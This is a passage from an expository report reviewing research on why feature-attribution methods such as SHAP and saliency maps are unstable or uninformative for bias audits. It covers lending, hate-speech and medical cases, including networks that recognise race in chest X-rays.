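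Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of case into a theorem. Earlier impossibility results, including one by Bilodeau and colleagues, did not deal with retraining. Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of inputs by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
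- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair.

Suppose that feature j scores higher than feature k in one model, and k scores higher than j in another. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it puts j above k for both models, but to be faithful to the second model it has to put k above j. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

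"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this report. The theorem would hold even if the scores were an inaccurate description of the model.

The theorem assumes only that two such models exist, and most of the paper is about when they do. The researchers focus particularly on gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. If two inputs carry the same information, whichever one the first tree happens to use gets most of the credit, because later trees gain less from using the other. Random forests train their trees independently, so the credit evens out between the two inputs.

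To quantify this, the researchers add axioms about how often boosted trees use each input, and derive that the favoured input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26. In their experiments, the ratio at that correlation was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and later add a correction factor that fits the simplest trees better.

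The ranking of two correlated inputs is unstable only when they are also about equally important. In records of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was consistently about three times as important and the ranking never changed. In a well-known set of breast cancer data, a measurement of the perimeter of cell nuclei and one of their area had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance. Their order was nearly random across 50 models, with a flip rate of 48%.

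It is less clear how similar the two inputs have to be. At a correlation of 0.9, there were no flips in one of the paper's experiments when the true effects of the inputs were 1.1 and 0.9, but a table elsewhere in the paper gives a flip rate of 48% for the same correlation and difference in effects.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which input ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. These were 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

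The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. A pair with a true disagreement rate of exactly 10% would pass the threshold only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would also pass 7.5% of the time by chance, and one passing pair is enough to count the whole dataset. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 90%. This may partly explain why nearly all the larger datasets failed.

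When inputs are correlated, differences in attribution scores between models could considerably affect individuals. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% had a different top reason depending on which model the lender used. The data were artificial, with a correlation of 0.7 between the types of income, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this happens with real lenders.

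Switching to conditional scores does not solve the problem in general. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same theorem applies to conditional rankings when two inputs have equal effects and the same position in the causal diagram. They note that their experiments on this point used the interventional setting of the standard SHAP software, and so did not test truly conditional scores.

### What this means for audits

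Caraker and colleagues apply their result to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose one input is a proxy for a protected attribute, and a second input is correlated with the first but harmless. If the two are about equally important on average across all the models that training might produce, an audit of any one model has about a 50% chance of ranking the proxy higher. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

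This theorem relies on more assumptions than the first. Besides correlation and similar importance, it requires a training procedure that treats the two inputs symmetrically. It also depends on the claim that exact ties between scores almost never happen, and the researchers call their argument for this claim informal.

They conclude that SHAP audits are "provably unreliable" in these conditions, and that the verdict depends on the random seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute. The second claim goes too far, because the seed can change how much the model relies on that attribute. The BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same data differed in how much they relied on gender. In the lending example, an auditor who finds that one model uses the group and another uses the postcode is right about both. But the auditor cannot assume that either finding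 holds for the next version of the model.

The theorem also concerns a comparison between two inputs. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model makes substantial use of postcodes need not rank postcode against income. The Lending Club figures show that even a comparison between two inputs can be stable when one clearly matters more.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness as a remedy. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different random seeds, calculates the average size of each input's SHAP scores in each model, and then averages the results across models. DASH doesn't change the lender's own model. In the lending example, if half the models used the group and half used the postcode, both inputs would get 0.25 and tie in the ranking.

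In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so ties require a threshold below which a gap is too small to count. The paper reports a tie if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie means that the models trained so far are not enough to determine which input is more important. It does not show that the two inputs are equally important.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so their ensembles of 50 could differ little or not at all. The proof that the averages converge needs all sixteen of the paper's axioms, whereas the basic impossibility theorem needs none. Training 25 copies takes little computation for a model of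 loan records, but is hardly possible for a large language model.

Averaging also turns the scores into a summary of what the lender's training procedure tends to produce. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the next version is likely to rely on a proxy, but less suitable for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. If the model that refused them used only the postcode, a notice that gave group and postcode as joint reasons would be stable from year to year but wrong about the decision.

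## Testing attribution methods against known bias

A stable attribution score can still mislead people about a model. This is hard to check in a real hiring or lending model because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have therefore worked out what the scores can reveal in principle and tested them on models whose biases they planted or could measure directly.

### What a score reveals about similar cases

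Auditors often want to know whether an output would change if one input changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attribution scores can answer this question. Some people already use them this way. For example, the paper cites a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result.

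The main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

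Attributions that satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to the difference between a model's output and its average output, can be identical for models that respond to an input in opposite ways. Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's age, and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60. Two versions of the model both give a 40-year-old a score of 0.6. Between 35 and 45, the score rises steadily with age in version A and falls steadily in version B. Outside that range, scores average about 0.47 in both versions, so the overall average is 0.5. Since age is the only input, its attribution must be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in both versions. The applicant cannot tell from this number whether being a year older would help or hurt. If scores outside the range averaged 0.6 instead, the attribution would be zero in both versions, although both use age.

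The general proof uses the same method. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, some model has both, because someone can adjust the model's outputs for very different applicants until the score reaches the chosen value. This requires a type of model that is flexible enough, such as a neural network of reasonable size, and a baseline that includes some cases outside the range of interest.

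Suppose an auditor has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model reacts to age. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it flags any model that does react, and its specificity is the lowest probability with which it clears any model that does not. The theorem is then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If an auditor uses attribution scores and guarantees to flag at least 80% of the models that react to age, they can guarantee to clear at most 20% of the models that do not. Flagging 80% of all models at random, without using the scores, would do equally well.

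The plain gradient escapes this result for very small changes, because it depends only on what the model does right next to the case in question. For larger changes it can fail too. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the input many times and run the model each time. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, then n random queries within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with a probability of

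1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a distance of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten inputs at once, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is cheap for an auditor who suspects the postcode column, but hopeless for one who is looking for an unknown combination of proxies among hundreds of columns.

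The theorem does not show that SHAP scores are wrong. In the age example, 0.1 correctly measures how this output compares with the average. The proof applies to inputs that vary continuously, although the researchers expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. It does not cover a yes-or-no input such as the group in the lending model, for which interventional SHAP gave the right answer.

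Bilodeau and colleagues' proof is a worst-case result, and trained models might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. However, they also prove that even for a very simple family of one-input formulas, with a suitable baseline, the attribution score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a related method sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These tests changed inputs by up to 10% of their range, which suits methods that look only at nearby cases.

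### How much the recipient has to know already

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for much less than Bilodeau and colleagues do. Someone who receives a prediction can imagine all the models that might have produced it. An explanation is informative if it lets them rule out at least one pattern of predictions that those models could make on other, randomly chosen cases. Whether it does so depends on which models the recipient thought possible to begin with:

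| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with limited steepness | the steepness is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the depth of the tree has a limit |
| A rule that most similar cases follow | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
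| A case with a different outcome | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a limit, or no closer case has a different outcome |

The last row describes counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of $35,000". Software usually finds such cases by a rough search, so a case closer to the original input may exist. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

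This standard is very strict, however. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, yet even these scores count as uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth. A thousand ordinary test predictions would also count as uninformative, because a deep enough tree could match all of them and do anything on new cases. People still trust test results because they accept conclusions that are probably true. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research.

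The practical advice is still sensible. A lender that sends out SHAP scores could also state how deep its trees are, or how much the output changes for slightly different applicants. Without this kind of information, the applicant has to assume the model is simple, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Planted shortcuts in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would notice a problem in an actual model, which theorems about possible models cannot show. They planted shortcuts in training images. One task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could recognise this class by the tag alone. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a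 blurred background instead of the tag. The researchers repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them to the class with the signal. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every signal and every class.

The researchers then drew saliency maps by four methods and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. On their scale of similarity, two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. These are the averages for images that contained the tag:

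| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, network uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. An auditor who sees a bright patch over a hospital tag therefore cannot conclude that the network uses the tag. All four methods struggled with the blurred background.

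An engineer who does not suspect that a network relies on a tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps that a normal network and a tag-reliant network produced for untagged images. They conclude that the maps would not have revealed the problem. The figures for hand X-rays only partly support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has only one network and so cannot make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

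The researchers also tested TCAV, which estimates how strongly the output for a class depends on a concept rather than on single pixels. The user defines the concept by supplying example images. When the researchers tested for the planted signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, the results for normal and tag-reliant networks were statistically indistinguishable. Ranking the training images by their influence on an output similarly helped only if someone knew to start from an image with the planted signal.

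In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They saw its predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. For the classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without an explanation was 4, with or without the warning. Among people who had not been warned, the median was 3 with each kind of explanation. The warning changed the median only with TCAV explanations, lowering it to 2, and the warned TCAV group was the only one that clearly rejected the classifier.

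Explanations may have raised some doubt even without a warning, since the median dropped from 4 to 3. But users shown training-image rankings also gave the normal classifier a median of 3, so they may have become more sceptical in general. The SmoothGrad result is a little more encouraging, because the normal classifier got a 4.

None of these signals was a social category, but hiring data can contain similar cues. The word "executed" in Amazon's résumés was like a tag that nobody knows to look for, and a writing style that runs through a whole résumé would be more like the blur.

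### Group words in hate-speech detection

An auditor of text can at least list the words that name a group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to test 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. The researchers trained small models, such as BERT, for the task and prompted larger chat models, such as Qwen3-4B, with a question. The test data were online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion but contained no slurs.

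The researchers measured bias directly by replacing group words in the comment, for instance words for Black people with words for White people, and recording how much the probability of the model's answer changed. They then looked at the largest attribution score on any group word in the comment. They wanted to know whether they could use these scores to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest model, and help train fairer ones.

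For identifying biased predictions, the answer depended heavily on the method. These are the correlations between attribution and measured bias for comments about race:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (size of effect) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient (size) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients (with sign) | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how much the output changes. Its success with BERT is not very surprising, because the measure of bias also records the change in output, after replacing the same word. Both are forms of the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The poor results for SHAP fit their theorem, but some of the weakness may be estimation error, because the software estimates SHAP scores from a sample of word combinations.

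Choosing the method that did best on a standard test of faithfulness was not a reliable way to find the one that best tracked bias. One common test removes the words with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. For BERT, DecompX did best on this test, but its correlation with bias was only 0.40. The model's attention weights did much worse on the test but had a correlation of 0.62. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness test covers every word in a comment, while a bias auditor cares about only a few of them.

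Even so, the better methods were useful for deciding which predictions to check. Sorting 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the size of the gradient on group words put about 98% of the measured bias in the top half. Swapping those words moved the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Prompting the model to report its own bias was far less effective. It flagged 86 of the 4,000 answers as influenced by bias, and those 86 were less sensitive to the swap than the rest.

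Attribution was a poor guide to which model was fairest. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting each chat model, most of them designed to reduce bias, and ranked them by their average attribution on group words. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler procedure of swapping the group words in a separate set of comments and measuring how much the model's output changed. For the chat models, that procedure ranked the prompting methods in exactly the right order. The researchers suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change how attribution scores behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. If the same is true of lending, a lower score for postcode in this year's model is weak evidence that the model has become fairer.

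The scores were more helpful in training. The researchers added a penalty to the loss:

loss = error on the task + α × average attribution on group words

A larger α pushes the model harder to ignore those words. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the differences between racial groups in how often BERT missed hate speech fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, the gap in accuracy between groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose the version of this model expected to have the most equal accuracy. Across the other methods and models, the most consistent benefit was a smaller gap in missed hate speech.

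Training a model against an explanation method can also make that method less useful for detecting bias later. After the researchers trained BERT to pay less attention to group words, attention weights became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, but occlusion and gradient size still worked. An auditor would do better to use a different method from the one the developers trained against.

All three experiments required a list of group words made in advance. To test this dependence, the researchers cut the gender list to five pronouns while still measuring bias with the full list of 222 words per gender. The scores detected bias almost as well as before. This suggests that an incomplete list can work for words that state a person's gender openly, but it doesn't show the same for subtler cues such as dialect.

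Wang and colleagues also asked six annotators to look at attributions for 48 comments about race and rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured bias was 0.43 when they saw the size of the occlusion effects, 0.25 when they saw SHAP attributions, and 0.12 when they saw attributions from a gradient method that they had rated the easiest to interpret. The researchers did not collect ratings from people who saw no explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

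Neither this study nor the one with dogs tested whether people notice unfairness through a proxy. The annotators could see a word for a racial group and judge whether the model had given it too much weight. With a postcode, they would first have to realise that it was related to race.

### Explanations that work better for some groups

Some audits compare the groups' average attributions, as Papanikou and colleagues propose. A difference could mean that the model treats the groups differently, but it could also mean that the explanations are less accurate for one of them.

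In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods that imitate a complicated model with a simpler one, as LIME does. They used data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. How well the simple model matched the original differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race. For the group with the worst match, it was up to 21% below the overall average. An overall measure of explanation quality can therefore hide poor explanations for a minority.

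They also proved how such errors distort an audit. Suppose a model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of 20 points, and the simple imitation approves 55% and 45%, a gap of 10. The imitation's average error is −5 points for group 1 and +5 for group 0, and the difference between these errors is exactly the 10 points by which it understates the gap. An auditor who looked only at the imitation would think the disparity was half its true size. Errors that cancel out within each group do not affect this comparison, but they can still give an applicant a wrong explanation. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the imitation reduced the differences in error between groups in some settings but did not remove them.

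Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for gender gaps in the quality of explanations of language models. They applied six attribution methods to five models and scored the explanations for faithfulness, simplicity and stability. Much of their data was pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference in scores between male and female sentences. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect.

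Gaps remained common when the researchers trained two models from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences. They conclude that the explanation methods partly cause the gaps, but the result does not establish this, because the models themselves could produce them. The task was to identify the gender in a sentence, and a model trained on balanced data can still do this with a lopsided rule: answer "female" if the sentence contains a word like "she", and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" then changes the answer, while deleting "he" does not, so an explanation that highlights "he" will look less faithful because of the model's rule. Consistent with this, the researchers noticed that, for any one model, the different explanation methods often favoured the same gender.

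### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for post-hoc explanations is that they only need to provide leads. They work with almost any model, so a hospital does not have to give up an accurate one to use them, and they can draw attention to something nobody had thought of. In a well-known example that Adebayo and colleagues recall, LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. Researchers can test such a lead by replacing the snow and running the classifier again. Ruling out a false lead takes only a few queries, so it matters little that the saliency map cannot prove anything by itself.

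The hate-speech results support this argument, since sorting predictions by their gradients put nearly all the bias into the half an auditor would check first. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. But the argument depends on explanations giving the auditor a lead to follow, and in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who did not already suspect the shortcut rarely got a clear one.

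It also assumes that whoever receives the explanation can then test the model. A developer can, and so can a regulator with enough access. An applicant refused a loan usually cannot rerun the model with a different postcode and has to rely on the lender's explanation. Günther and colleagues note that a provider can manipulate many of these methods to make a biased model appear unbiased.

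## X-ray models that recognise race

Neural networks can recognise race in chest X-rays with great accuracy, although radiologists generally assume that the images do not reveal it. Researchers have been trying since 2021 to find out how the networks do this and so far have only a partial answer. An auditor checking a hate-speech model for racial bias can start from a list of words that name racial groups, but no equivalent list exists for X-rays.

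### Missed illness in some groups

The search started from a disparity in underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks to detect disease using three public collections of chest X-rays, totalling 707,626 images. They were most concerned about ill patients whom a network labels "no finding", because a hospital that used the network to decide who sees a doctor first would put these patients at the back of the queue. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill patients who get this label.

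Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, recorded race. In that collection, underdiagnosis was more common among Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes. But the networks also wrongly flagged healthy patients in these groups as ill less often, so their scores for these groups leaned towards "healthy" rather than being simply less accurate.

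This could have several causes. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and either the software or the radiologists may have overlooked more illness in some groups. A network may also be more likely to label patients healthy if their group is healthier on average, as the under-20s were. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that later work by Glocker and colleagues found that such disparities tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

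In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether and how networks can recognise a patient's race from the image itself. They did not test whether diagnostic networks use this ability.

### How accurately networks recognise race

The researchers trained standard image networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. For new patients from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. An AUC of 0.98 for Black patients means that, given a randomly chosen Black patient and a randomly chosen patient from the other groups, the network gives the Black patient the higher score for "Black" 98% of the time. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. The method also worked on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

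The networks worked at other hospitals, so they probably did not depend on a quirk of one X-ray department, such as the style of the markers technicians place in the corner of the image. However, all the chest X-rays came from US hospitals, which may share some practices.

Jabbour and colleagues had earlier obtained a much weaker result, an AUC of 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest this was because most of the network was trained on other hospitals' images, and only its final layers on these X-rays.

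### Ruling out body build and disease

The obvious explanation is that the groups differ in some known way that shows up on an X-ray. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from the known differences alone:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

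None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Networks also still recognised race among patients who were alike in body mass index or disease status. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.99 within each range of body mass index and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no sign of disease.

One result fits less well. When the researchers trained a network on data with diseases equally distributed between the groups, the AUC for Black patients fell to 0.75. The figure appears in a table, but the main text does not discuss it. Balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

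The tests also rule out less than they seem to. The disease labels only recorded whether a condition was present, while an X-ray also shows how severe it is and where. Weak cues can also add up. Suppose a network can measure n independent cues, each of which would give an AUC of 0.61 by itself. If every cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the combined AUC is

Φ(0.28 × √n)

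where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 54 such cues, this comes to 0.98. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. The one combination they tested, in the last row of the table, had only a few ingredients.

### Damaging the image

The researchers next altered the X-rays in various ways to see what would stop a network from recognising race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, gives some of these results in more detail, and the table draws on both versions. On unaltered images, the type of network used in most of these tests scored 0.93 to 0.94, and the type used in the two tests of reduced resolution scored about 0.98.

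| Change to the image | Network trained on changed images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness clipped at 60%, to hide bone density | Yes | 0.94–0.96 |
| One of nine patches removed | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one of nine patches kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
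| Lungs hidden | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs hidden | No | 0.68–0.74 |

The middle column matters for interpreting the scores. If a network trained on changed images can still recognise race, the information must have survived the change. If a network trained on ordinary images does badly on changed ones, the information may be gone, or the changed images may just be too different from its training images. The high scores in the upper half therefore show that information about race survived, but the low scores for blurred images and for lungs alone could have either explanation.

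Clipping the brightness makes bones look flatter, but the researchers had no way to check whether some bone remained visible. They say that the score from a single patch was "almost identical" to the score from the whole image in most cases. That is roughly true of the three patches along the top, which scored 0.87 or 0.88, but the middle row scored 0.81 or 0.82, and the patch at the bottom centre only 0.60.

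Networks also recognised race in filtered X-rays. Any image can be built from wave patterns, with coarse waves forming the broad shapes and fine waves the edges and texture, and filtering removes some of these waves. Networks trained on only the coarse waves recognised race until the images were very blurred. Those trained on only the fine waves still recognised it in pictures that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays. With only a narrow band of fairly fine waves, a network still reached an AUC of 0.84.

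### Where and what

The team also drew Grad-CAM saliency maps. Radiologists looked at maps for several kinds of image and saw no consistent pattern. The team then used a rectangle to cover the regions the maps had highlighted and tested the network again. The AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

It is hard to say how much of this fall came from losing the marked regions, because the network had not been trained on images with rectangles over them. But the network could clearly still recognise race from the rest of the image. Together with the patch results, this suggests that the cues are spread across the image, so asking where they are is unhelpful.

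Suppose a hospital's X-rays of one group were all slightly darker than the rest. A network could recognise the group from any patch, so removing one patch would make no difference. A saliency map would still highlight some regions, but none of them would explain the prediction, because the cue would be the overall brightness. In this respect, the results would look much like those Gichoya and colleagues reported.

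Brightness can't be the whole explanation. Removing the coarse waves from an image also removes differences in overall brightness, but networks could still recognise race afterwards. A 4 × 4 image is only sixteen grey squares, with no texture, yet it still gave an AUC above 0.6. So there must be at least two kinds of cue, one in the fine detail and one in the broad layout or brightness, though none of the tests identifies either.

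Even if the cue were in one place, a saliency map would not show which property of that place the network was using. If a map marks the collarbone, the network might be responding to the bone's height, its brightness or the sharpness of its edge. These could have different causes, such as the patient's posture, their bone density or the machine settings.

### How hospitals take the picture

Later studies looked at machine settings and other aspects of how hospitals produce the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks could recognise race without seeing any anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels at each level of grey, which discards all information about shape and position. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts were enough to identify race. In one of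 Gichoya and colleagues' tests, average pixel values for different tissues gave an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Both results can be true, because two images can have the same average but very different mixtures of light and dark.

The mixture of greys in a chest X-ray depends partly on the patient's body and partly on the exposure, the machine and the image-processing software. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that these technical factors influenced networks trained to predict race in two popular collections of chest X-rays, and that this influence partly reflected biases in the original clinical data. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the position from which the X-ray was taken contributed a great deal. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) also attribute race prediction on chest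 X-rays to confounders, which are other factors that vary with race.

Lotter then adjusted a diagnostic model's outputs to compensate for the technical differences. The adjustment did not use patients' race, but it reduced the underdiagnosis bias that earlier researchers had found.

For example, suppose a network misses 10% of ill patients on standard X-rays and 20% on portable ones. If 20% of the ill patients in one group and 50% in another have portable X-rays, the network will miss 12% of the first group and 15% of the second. Setting a separate cut-off for each type of X-ray, so that the network misses 13% of ill patients on both, closes the gap without anyone needing to know a patient's race or what else in the image might reveal it.

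Lotter's result is the most useful of the partial explanations because it connects a cue for race to a disparity in diagnosis. It does not show how much of the race prediction comes from the technical factors, and Lotter cautions that many factors probably contribute to both the prediction and the disparity.

### Redrawing the image to find the cue

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to answer the "what" question directly. Their method, StylEx, redraws an image with one visible property changed at a time and records how a classifier's output changes. It has four steps:

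1. Train a classifier. For race, this was a network that separated Black patients from others in the Boston X-rays with an AUC of 0.96.
2. Train an image generator to redraw real X-rays. The training penalises pictures that look unrealistic, differ from the original, or get a different output from the classifier. The last penalty pushes the generator to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to, even if people would not notice it.
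3. Turn each of the generator's internal settings up and down on 1,000 images. There are 5,952 settings, but the researchers discard the first 2,048 because these tend to cause crude, unrealistic changes. They keep a setting if it often moves the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction, which leaves about ten per classifier.
4. Show the changes to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who describe each one and suggest why it might help the classifier.

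The clearest social cue came from a classifier that had learned to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of eyes. One setting that raised the predicted risk made the person's eyeliner thicker and darker, and also raised the predicted probability that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a cue to sex. A saliency map could have marked the eyelid without revealing this. A doctor might have found such a map reassuring, because a pale inner eyelid is a well-known sign of anaemia.

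Lang and colleagues report that a race classifier's output for "Black" rose when the bones in a chest X-ray stood out more clearly, and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher relative to the top of the lungs.

The collarbone shows how hard it is to explain why a classifier links a feature to race, even once the feature has been identified. Hospitals usually take chest X-rays from behind, with the patient standing. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff use a portable machine at the bedside and take the image from the front, which makes the collarbones appear higher. The panel expected portable images to be more common among Black patients, who are more likely to be in hospital, so it expected higher collarbones to raise the classifier's output for "Black", but they lowered it.

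The researchers then checked the data and found that 75.9% of the collection's X-rays of White patients were taken from the front, compared with 68.9% of those of Black patients. This difference fits the classifier's behaviour and casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' presumption that the hospital took X-rays the same way regardless of race. But the panel found this explanation only after its first one had failed, and Lang and colleagues say that a complete account needs further work.

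The difference in viewpoint is also small. Using only whether an X-ray was taken from the front or from behind, one could separate Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.54. Collarbone height may carry more information than viewpoint, for example about posture, but viewpoint alone is far too weak to explain an AUC of 0.96.

Denser bones stand out more on an X-ray, and average bone density differs between racial groups. The panel would not conclude that this difference was biological, because nutrition and other environmental factors also affect bones, and the data did not record them. Larger upper lungs are a sign of a chronic lung disease that doctors may screen for less often in Black patients.

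Lang and colleagues changed the bones in the images and saw a trained classifier respond, so that classifier was sensitive to them. This is compatible with the finding by Gichoya and colleagues that networks did just as well after clipping had hidden bone density. They trained new networks without that cue, and those networks learned to use others. A network can rely on a cue that it could easily replace, as with correlated columns in a loan file.

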